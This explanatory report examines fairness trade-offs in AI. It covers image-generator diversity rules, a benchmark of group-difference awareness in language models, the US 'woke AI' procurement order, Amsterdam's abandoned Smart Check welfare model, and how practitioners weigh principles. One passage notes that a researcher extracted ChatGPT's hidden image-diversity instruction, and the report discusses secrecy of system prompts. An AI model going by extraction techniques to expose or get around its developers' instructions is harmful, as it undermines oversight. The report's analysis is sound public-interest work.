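| Target | Black doctors in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for each of five official racial groups | 20 |
| The same share as in the population | 14 |
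| The same share as among real doctors | 6 |
| No adjustment | Unclear, perhaps fewer than 6 |

This conflict is strict because no set of pictures can meet the first three targets at once. The developer settles it for every user who doesn't specify whom to show. The conflict over the German soldiers is only practical, because a system that recognises the setting can draw a range of doctors and still draw accurate soldiers. But recognising the setting takes some judgement. A teacher who wants pictures of Vikings for a school play may well prefer a mixed cast.

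### A test of when groups should be treated differently

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have this judgement. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating every group the same, so a model could do well on those 32 by ignoring group differences.

Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, split into eight parts of 2,000. The right answer treats two groups alike in half of the questions and distinguishes between them in the other half. For example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap.

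Four parts are descriptive, with questions that facts or law settle, such as which groups are over-represented in an occupation. The other four are normative, so the answers depend on values. One question is whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

Each model receives two scores. Difference awareness is how often the model picks the right group when a question involves a real difference. Contextual awareness falls when the model picks a group where there is no real difference. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 where none does. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 75%. Guessing would score about 33% on both.

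Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on popular older benchmarks, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 95% on those but rarely above 75% on the new test. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness.

Without retraining the models, the researchers gave three of the larger ones four different instructions to avoid bias, including one saying it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most on the normative questions. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups could argue for asylum. Some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences led them to report more differences where there were none.

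These results support the view that Gemini's first fault was more than a badly worded rule, since no single instruction told the models when to apply the rule. The evidence is indirect, because the test covers text rather than pictures and the models are two years old. The normative scores depend on the researchers' values, and someone who opposes affirmative action would mark some of the "wrong" answers as right. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the parts of the test that suit their purpose and not to average the scores.

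### Instructions that users could not see

A user who typed "a doctor" and received a picture of a South Asian woman could not tell from the picture whether the woman's gender and ethnicity resulted from an instruction added to the request or from the model alone. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it adjusted such requests, but did not say what it added. ChatGPT's exact rule became public because Leben extracted it. By the following month, OpenAI had removed the rule without explaining why.

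Conitzer and Leben argue for publishing such instructions so that outsiders can debate them and find their flaws. They accept that secrecy may be justified for some rules, since someone who knows how a chatbot blocks plans for a crime may get around the block more easily. That risk hardly applies to a rule about who appears in a picture of doctors. Publishing the rule might even have helped Google, because readers could have asked how an instruction to show a range of people would affect pictures of Vikings.

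Developers now disclose more to programmers than to ordinary users. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that one of OpenAI's programming interfaces returns the rewritten request in a field called "revised_prompt". The field shows what the system changed, but not the instruction that led to the change. In January 2024, a programmer who had asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends reported that the rewrite gave the children five different ethnic identities.

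Rewriting prompts can also make it harder for users to get the images they want, for reasons unrelated to diversity. Popular AI describes an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images. Automatic rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%.

### The dispute over "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, an apparent reference to Gemini. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles:

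- **Truth-seeking:** the model puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers do not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology that replaces truth with preferred outcomes. Its supporters can point out that Gemini's pictures were false, that Google itself called them wrong, and that millions of people learn from such systems. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that the order covers only what the government buys, which leaves private products alone. Trump said more bluntly that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

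Critics worry about the bias that remains when developers stop correcting it. Brookings, an American think tank, contrasted the order with President Biden's earlier one, which had warned that irresponsible AI reproduces and intensifies existing inequalities. The figures for Stable Diffusion show that leaving a model unadjusted does not automatically make it neutral. If a government office illustrates a leaflet about scientists with a model that draws 10% women, the leaflet misrepresents a profession in which 48% are women. Adjusting the model towards the real figure would serve truth-seeking, yet the order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI. A defender could answer that the order objects to distorting facts, not to correcting them, and its wording allows either reading.

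A company can also comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results instead of removing every judgement from its model. A published diversity rule might therefore be acceptable under this principle, but images of Black Nazi soldiers would still violate the first one.

Detailed guidance followed on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies to ask sellers for at least an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. Where practicable, it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the model's parameters. If a seller refuses to correct a violation,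 the agency can end the contract, and under the order the seller must pay for removing the system.

The firm requirements cover models that produce text. For image generators, agencies only have to follow the guidance "where practicable" when requesting documents, so the firm requirements largely exclude the order's best-known example. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

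In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the two principles but doubts that the government will enforce them. Sellers may test their own models, and the public has no right to see the documents. Hickok also objects that agencies kept using Grok, xAI's chatbot, after campaigners reported that it had repeated Holocaust-denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa.

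Existing contracts are another weak point. Agencies should add the new terms where feasible, and at the latest before they extend a contract. But xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so it could supply Grok until about March 2027 without accepting the new terms.

### Image models in 2026

Newer systems are better equipped to recognise the setting of a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a mode that reasons and searches the web before it draws. Such a system could look up the Founding Fathers instead of applying a general rule, though OpenAI has not reported a test of this. The company planned to retire DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

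OpenAI has also tried to reduce unnecessary refusals, which were Gemini's second fault. When the company launched an earlier image model in March 2025, its head of model behaviour used Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* to describe a shift away from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects. According to Popular AI, OpenAI wrote in that model's documentation that it aimed to show a broader range of people while following users' explicit wishes, and acknowledged that the choices might not match the population of a particular culture or place.

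It is harder to tell what the latest models do by default. The documentation for Images 2.0 and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers its successor, report how often the systems block violent, sexual or hateful pictures. Neither document measures who appears in ordinary pictures or mentions an instruction about diversity. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from them whether OpenAI dropped the adjustment, moved it into training or still uses it without saying so.

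Gupta and Brown ran a small comparison of Stable Diffusion and GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-image-1 drew men in about 69% of 100 pictures covering five occupations, compared with 85% for Stable Diffusion. The comparison probably favors OpenAI's model, because the researchers had chosen the five occupations in which Stable Diffusion was most skewed.

Complaints about both unwanted diversity and racial bias continue. In September 2025, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly reported unwanted ethnic mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) reports that Google faced criticism in August 2026 because Gemini had reproduced biases that people considered racist. It also covers a study by the AI safety company Giskard, which found harmful stereotypes in all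 23 models it tested.

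## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair and open welfare check

Users of ChatGPT and Gemini could not see the instructions that determined which people those systems drew. Amsterdam tried to be more open with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a type of model that people can read, excluded sex, nationality and age from its inputs, tested it for bias, asked outsiders to review it and published a description. The city abandoned the project in November 2023, after a live pilot.

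The non-profit Lighthouse Reports, which had examined similar systems elsewhere in Europe, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their article, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), explains why officials wanted a new method. The city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations into applications. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime.

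The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that Smart Check would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city 2.4 million euros a year.

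Officials also knew what could go wrong. Over six years, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Most of these parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. Some versions also include curves for pairs of inputs.

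Suppose an applicant starts from a base value of −0.1. Her earlier benefits add 0.6, her savings subtract 0.4 and her three addresses add 0.3, for a total of 0.4. The standard formula e^0.4/(1 + e^0.4) turns this into a score of 0.60. Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so the model would flag hers. If she had only one address and it added nothing, the total would be 0.1 and the score 0.52, and the model would not flag her application. An official can read these steps directly from the model, without a surrogate model that may work differently.

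Employees made the decisions on applications that the model flagged. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Second, the city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If investigators had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn the same bias.

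According to the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's developers, leaving out a trait such as nationality often doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because other inputs can act as proxies for that trait. Smart Check also left out postcodes, but the city could not be sure it had found every proxy. It therefore had to test the results using data it had withheld from the model, including sex, age and nationality.

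Nationality is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the city could use it more easily than ethnic origin. But nationality, like country of birth in the DUO audit, is only a rough guide to ethnicity.

### Choosing a definition of fairness

The table shows how the first version of the model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. The figures come from the published methodology for Lighthouse Reports' investigation *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

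| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people whom it flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the second suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the third, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share. Officials saw the main harm as being investigated without good cause, and they wanted every group to carry an equal part of that burden. They rejected the second measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

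A weakness of the city's measure is that it can be equal for both groups even when innocent people in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The same figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved an investigation, according to the investigators. Suppose the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants. Those mistakes would have fallen on the 40% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. An innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of a wrongful flag, against 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

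### From the first test to the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm.

| Who or what chose the applications | Wrongful flags by nationality | Wrongful flags by sex |
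|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More likely for Dutch applicants | More likely for women |
| First model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely for non-Western as for Western nationalities | 14% more likely for men |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more likely for men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | More likely for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

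To correct the first model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In an invented example, investigators labelled 240 of the 600 people with a Western nationality (40%) and 240 of the 400 with a non-Western nationality (60%) as worth investigating, or 48% overall. The developers could count each labelled case 1.2 times if the person is Western and 0.8 times if not. They could count each of the other cases 0.87 times if the person is Western and 1.3 times if not. Both groups then have a rate of 48%, and inputs that correlate with nationality become less useful to the model.

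Reweighting treats the difference between 40% and 60% as something the model should not learn, whether it comes from biased investigators or from real differences in the applications. Reweighting also means nationality helped shape the model, even though Smart Check was never given the nationality of the people it scored.

The reweighting removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Among people with nothing to investigate, full-time parents had already been flagged more often than others, and the reweighting widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

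Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed if groups differ in the share of people who deserve an investigation. The theorems from the COMPAS dispute rule out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. A perfect version of Smart Check would have flagged 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones, a gap of 13 points instead of 18, and would have flagged nobody wrongly.

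The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The newsrooms found that Smart Check led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction and now affected Dutch applicants and women.

The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It says the final evaluation found fewer wrongful flags than under the old method, that the model seemed to perform better, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. The newsrooms' version is better supported, because Lighthouse obtained results from the pilot and published its data and code, while the website gives no figures. But no comparison with caseworkers could be very reliable, because Smart Check had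 replaced their selection during the pilot and could only be compared with their earlier record.

Both accounts of the bias may be right. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 40 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 49 of 800. A difference of nine people could easily be due to chance, so the city could find a gap in the pilot and still not know whether the model was biased.

Lighthouse thinks the cut-off was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases deserved an investigation but only 7% of new applications did. An applicant with a score of 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of deserving one. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the published results don't show whether it came from the reweighting, a change in who applied or chance.

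The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed on 17 April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros on the consultancy Deloitte.

### How much outsiders could check

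Amsterdam handed over the code, the documents and several versions of the model soon after Lighthouse asked for them. In other investigations, getting such material had taken the journalists months or years. They used it to build an imaginary applicant and see how the model would score that applicant.

But the journalists could not tell from the model alone whether it was fair. Its curves show how much a second address adds to a score, but not whether foreigners are more likely to have one. To find that out, the journalists needed the results of real applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the GDPR barred the city from sharing them.

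The journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The Dutch statistics office helped to examine DUO's student grant checks in a similar way, but in Amsterdam the organisation under investigation did the calculations. Lighthouse acknowledges that the city could have sent false numbers, though it saw no sign of this and the results largely matched internal reports. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, because it no longer knew exactly which cases it had used for training and which for testing.

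The conflict between openness and applicants' privacy was therefore practical, and the two sides mostly solved it, though it took time and required some trust. An independent body with access to the records could have reduced the need for trust.

The city was less open towards its own politicians. Council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the council, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. The model's entry in the public register, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally and selects applications better than caseworkers do. The entry does not mention that the pilot cast doubt on both claims.

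### Did readability cost fairness?

Developers often choose simple models, hoping people can spot unfairness in them. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proved that simplicity can itself cause unfairness.

The theorem concerns an institution that ranks applicants and admits the best. An applicant's true quality depends on various features but not on their group. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that fewer of its members have the features that go with high quality. A simple rule ignores some of the features and gives everyone who matches on the rest their average score. According to the theorem, for every such rule there is a more complex one that never lowers the average quality of those admitted or the share who come from the disadvantaged group, however many people the institution admits, and that raises both for some number of places.

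In an invented example, a college admits students based on their grades and ignores their essays, but only students with both high grades and a strong essay graduate.

| Applicants | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| High grades, strong essay | 60 | 10 |
| High grades, weak essay | 20 | 30 |
| Low grades | 20 | 60 |

The college has 30 places and draws lots among the 120 applicants with high grades. On average, 17.5 of the admitted students will graduate and 10 will be disadvantaged. Admitting the 10 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first, then drawing lots for the other 20 places, raises these averages to about 21 graduates and 15 disadvantaged students.

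Under the second part of the theorem, ignoring the essays gives the college a reason to use group membership. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from knowing an applicant's group. Without them, group membership is informative, because 75% of advantaged applicants with high grades would graduate but only 25% of disadvantaged ones would. A college that cared only about graduation would then prefer the advantaged group, even over disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays.

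Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a similar effect in Agan and Starr's field experiment on American laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. These laws were meant to help people with convictions, but racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see an applicant's record guessed it from race instead.

The theorem shows that a simple rule is never the best possible, but not that reading the essays is enough to make admissions fairer. If the college admitted the 70 applicants with high grades and strong essays, whatever their group, all of them would graduate but only 14% would be disadvantaged, compared with 33% under the simple rule. The better rule in the example works because it puts disadvantaged applicants with strong essays ahead of equally good applicants from the other group. Where the groups are ethnic, a public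 body would often break discrimination law by doing this.

Amsterdam's experience doesn't really test the theorem. The city simplified the model when it dropped some inputs, but it compared Smart Check with caseworkers and published no results for a more complex model trained on the same cases. An explainable boosting machine also isn't simple in the theorem's sense, because it adds up curves instead of averaging across similar people. Reweighting deliberately moves the scores away from the averages that the theorem assumes. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Taming the Triangle*, a survey by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, describes experiments in which changing the number of inputs made the results more or less fair depending on the data.

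The problems that did appear probably had other causes, such as subjective labels, unrepresentative training cases and a low cut-off. A less readable model trained on the same cases would have had the same problems, and officials might have found them harder to trace.

### Should the city have built it at all?

The city presented Smart Check in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council objected to using age as a sign of risk and to the lack of democratic control. It also called the system disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the model would process the personal data of about 97 honest applicants for every 3 dishonest ones. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

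The city removed age and some other inputs in response, and went ahead. openresearch.amsterdam presents this as successful participation because the advice improved the model. But the council had asked the city not to have a model at all, and had no power to insist. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, said everyone had been against the model.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, reached the same conclusion for different reasons. He argued that correcting for nationality does not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. This objection is hard to answer because each smaller group contains fewer people to test. He also questioned whether a city may judge people by how others behaved in the past. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because Smart Check risked automating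 unequal treatment and the city had not shown that its need for the system justified that risk.

Amnesty International (2023) objected more generally that it is practically impossible to develop such systems without bias or discrimination. It thinks governments should not use AI at all for decisions like these. Algorithm Audit, the foundation that examined DUO's checks, would allow algorithms to profile welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex.

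Supporters reply that the alternative is biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold officials. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about the caseworkers' bias, she answered that the council had always called the old process discriminatory.

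Her answer shows that the two sides were comparing Smart Check with different things. Berkers compared it with the caseworkers, and by that standard the first tests gave the city a reason to continue, but the pilot did not. The Participation Council wanted less suspicion altogether. Its members thought the city should worry more about rising living costs and the endless paperwork that recipients face. A fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would not address the objection that the city investigates too many people.

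The objection that no system can be free of bias is weaker on its own, since it would also rule out caseworkers. It becomes stronger when combined with the point about need. If a model finds no more errors than caseworkers do, as the newsrooms concluded here, the city gains little that could justify even a small risk of discrimination. Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness, also considers it almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely. But in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university magazine *Cursor*, she calls it a difficult question whether governments should stop using algorithms to detect fraud. She would rather address the causes of fraud and discrimination.

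Others share the council's distrust. A study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated decisions about them.

### Back to caseworkers

Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. Caseworkers choose whom to investigate, as before. The city promised a report on human bias in this process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

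The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, lists the safeguards against biased caseworkers. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city neither asks for nor records applicants' religion or origin. Not having this information makes it harder for caseworkers to discriminate openly, but also harder for the city to find out whether they discriminate at all.

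Complaints are a poor measure of discrimination by caseworkers. The city received 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023, and since 2020 only four had been registered with the word "discrimination" in the description. But the city did not sort these complaints by subject, and applicants can rarely know how a caseworker treated somebody else. The letter also promises lower fines and says the city will not label people as fraudsters for small mistakes. These changes would make a wrongful investigation less harmful, whether a caseworker or an algorithm selects the applicant.

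Amsterdam still uses algorithms elsewhere. In October 2023, a month before Smart Check ended, the City of Amsterdam (2023) told its audit office that giving them up entirely was neither possible nor desirable. De Zwart has asked why the city doesn't build one to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* describes a similar tool, which the city has had since July 2022. It combines information about low-income households so that everyone eligible for the city's support schemes can use them. The register's *Discharge advice tool* describes another algorithm, which has picked out the requests for local tax relief that qualify since July 2025. An official makes the final decision.

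## How practitioners decide between principles

Amsterdam's officials knew they were choosing between definitions of fairness, and they recorded their reasons. Interviews with people who build AI elsewhere suggest this is unusual. Many settle a conflict between principles while picking data or a model, without treating the choice as an ethical one. Others leave the decision to a client or manager.

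### Scientists at CSIRO

Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO between February and April 2021 for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*. They gave each participant a summary of the Australian government's eight AI principles and asked which mattered most in their work. Transparency or explanation came up in 18 interviews, privacy in 17 and fairness in 10.

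One scientist wanted equal treatment in some systems but not in others. This person thought a loan system should apply the same rule to every population, but medical researchers may need to exclude people. If the data covers only one ethnic group, there is less variation to hide the signal, and the team can check later whether the result holds for other groups. In practice, inclusion can therefore conflict with getting a working model soon. Exclusion puts the other groups at a disadvantage, which continues if the team never does the later check.

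Another interviewee, who worked with Indigenous communities, deliberately gave up equal treatment. The team wanted a system that was openly biased towards an Indigenous group's knowledge and worldview, because a supposedly neutral design would have reflected someone else's.

Several interviewees had weighed openness or explanation against data protection. One said that finding out who was responsible for a failure could require sensitive information that the organisations involved refused to share. In the Indigenous project, open access to the data conflicted with the communities' ownership of it, so the interviewee suggested publishing the methods and keeping the data closed. A third suggested releasing synthetic data with similar statistical properties, so that outsiders could test the algorithm without seeing real records.

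Practitioners sometimes put explanation ahead of accuracy. One team chose a model that performed slightly worse because its reasoning was easier to convey. When the team first met the people who would use the system, nobody asked how accurate it was, but they wanted to see what each risk score was based on. One scientist, however, needed explanations only until it was clear that a system worked most of the time.

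Practitioners made some decisions so early that they were hard to recognize as decisions. One interviewee chose data that raised no privacy concerns because other data was too difficult to handle. This avoids the conflict but also determines which problems get studied. Another discussed data access in the first meetings with potential customers because a project might not go ahead without it. A third said that a team can rarely go back and rerun everything with different assumptions.

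The interviews cover one organisation and rely on what people remembered and chose to mention. Research scientists may also have more freedom to turn down a project than company employees do.

### Staff in public bodies

Figueras, Verhagen and Cerratto Pargman (2022), in *Exploring tensions in Responsible AI in practice*, interviewed people who build AI in or for Swedish public organisations and found tensions in how these practitioners interpreted the principles in their work. This complicates the CSIRO accounts, because colleagues may disagree about whether transparency conflicts with privacy at all if one takes transparency to mean publishing the code and another explaining decisions to citizens.

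Public bodies do not always have a procedure for deciding between principles. *Improvising Accountability* draws on a year and a half spent inside a Dutch regulator that was developing AI to choose whom to inspect. Staff made up their own structures for meeting transparency requirements where formal ones were missing. The findings are preliminary, but they suggest that how a principle is applied can depend heavily on which employees happen to take it up.

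### What privacy professionals and developers do

Privacy professionals might seem the most likely people to notice these conflicts, because they write, review or advise on the data protection impact assessments that the GDPR requires organisations to carry out before any high-risk use of personal data. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 of these professionals in 17 countries, held in early 2025. One question was how they handled conflicts between data protection goals and other values, such as between collecting little data and being transparent and fair.

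Most of the 25 practitioners who answered had no method for assessing trade-offs between principles. Nine said they assessed them, seven thought the decision belonged to the company, and five described how organisations ought to handle them. One consultant had never assessed a trade-off and thought that doing so would only add to the burden.

The nine practitioners took different approaches. A British adviser weighed the aim of collecting little data against a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness by asking what was necessary and proportionate, and was prepared to stop a project if it looked too risky overall. A Dutch consultant recommended a separate meeting with everyone concerned, but had not heard of others doing this. A Polish head of privacy, who was not one of the nine, disliked trade-offs and blocked any activity whose risks were too high.

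Fairness often loses to practical concerns rather than to another principle. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Fairness frequently came second to model performance, delivery deadlines and unfinished features. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, so they would have been unlikely to notice a conflict between the two.

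Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 practitioner studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave ethical work a lower priority than other AI development. A team facing a launch deadline may therefore never weigh privacy against fairness.

### Who decides, and who notices

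Whoever controls the data, the budget or the schedule usually decides, so advisers can describe a trade-off well and still have no say in the decision. At CSIRO, the decision often fell to the client or the owner of the data. Among the privacy professionals, a Swedish specialist would pass a conflict up to senior managers, and a Belgian consultant said the company had to resolve it. In one company, senior leaders had to formally accept any high risk that staff could not reduce in time.

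The people affected by these decisions rarely take part in them. Eleven of the privacy professionals said that organisations seldom or never consulted the people whose data they used. According to Deng and colleagues, companies have begun to involve users more, but mostly after the main features are finished.

Who is missing matters because people have different priorities. Four of the surveys in that review asked practitioners to rank the principles. Privacy came first in all four, but fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two and lower in the other two. One survey also questioned the American public, who cared more about transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did. People disagree even within a single principle. Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe and found little agreement on which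 privacy risks were most serious.

Indirect evidence suggests that practitioners often choose between principles without noticing. These choices are hard to count because interviewers can ask only about the ones people remember. In many studies from 2019 to 2022, developers had not considered fairness or explanation relevant to their work before a researcher raised the subject. Awareness has since grown faster than knowledge. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners tried to make a model fairer by deleting people's sex from the data. This can make bias harder to detect, even though it appears to help both privacy and equal treatment.

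The division of labour makes such mistakes more likely. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. Security and privacy staff knew less than average about most ethical principles except data protection and the right to privacy, and concentrated on measures such as encryption and access control. Someone in that role could approve noisier data without realising that it would reduce accuracy for small groups.

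### Five methods for making the choice

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* compares five methods for choosing deliberately, from the crudest to the most demanding.

The crudest method is to let one principle dominate. A team might always put accuracy before privacy because privacy is expensive, or always put privacy first because a regulator is watching. This takes almost no effort, but it ignores how much is gained or lost, so a team that puts accuracy first would accept a large loss of privacy for a tiny gain in accuracy. The method makes sense if the law has already settled the order. Otherwise it can amount to ethics washing, where an organisation does the minimum and presents it as a principle.

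In **reducing risk and compensating**, the team estimates how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do, then considers whether giving up part of a principle would lower the risk. If so, it adds safeguards to make up for the loss. To guard against impostors, for example, a bank could ask customers for face images as well as passwords, and protect the images with extra security.

This method needs reliable estimates, which are hard to get. Suppose impostors cost the bank a million euros a year, and face images would cut this to 250,000. The bank has 100,000 customers and puts the harm of a leak at 100 euros each, or 10 million in total. If the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, the expected harm is 100,000 euros and the images look worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is a million euros, more than the 750,000 saved. Few banks could say with confidence which figure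 is closer. The totals also obscure that the savings go largely to the bank, while a leak would hurt its customers, who cannot replace their faces as they would a password. Teams tend to use this method late in the design, when they are adding safeguards to an existing system.

In **requirements analysis**, the team lists the possible models and kinds of data before building anything, and notes how each would affect each principle. The paper's example is a system that recognises bank customers by voice, or by voice and face. It can use a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, or a deep neural network, which is 5% more accurate but harder to explain. Adding face images raises accuracy by 10% but requires more personal data. The table assumes that the two gains add up.

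| Design | Gain in accuracy | Explanation | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, voice | None | Easier | Voice |
| Neural network, voice | 5% | Harder | Voice |
| Markov model, voice and face | 10% | Easier | Voice and face |
| Neural network, voice and face | 15% | Harder | Voice and face |

A bank that needs 8% more accuracy has to collect face images, but it can then keep the model that is easier to explain. If 4% is enough, it can leave out the face images but has to use the neural network, which is harder to explain. The method is good for exposing such choices while they are still easy to change. However, the bank has to know each design's effects before building the system, and the comparison soon becomes unwieldy. Five models, five kinds of data and four privacy settings make 100 designs. The method also does not determine whether explanation or privacy matters more.

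**Weighted ranking** does give an answer. The team scores each design on each principle, multiplies the scores by weights that add up to one, and picks the highest total. Suppose two systems have these scores:

| | Explanation | Privacy | Fairness | Total, equal weights | Total, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
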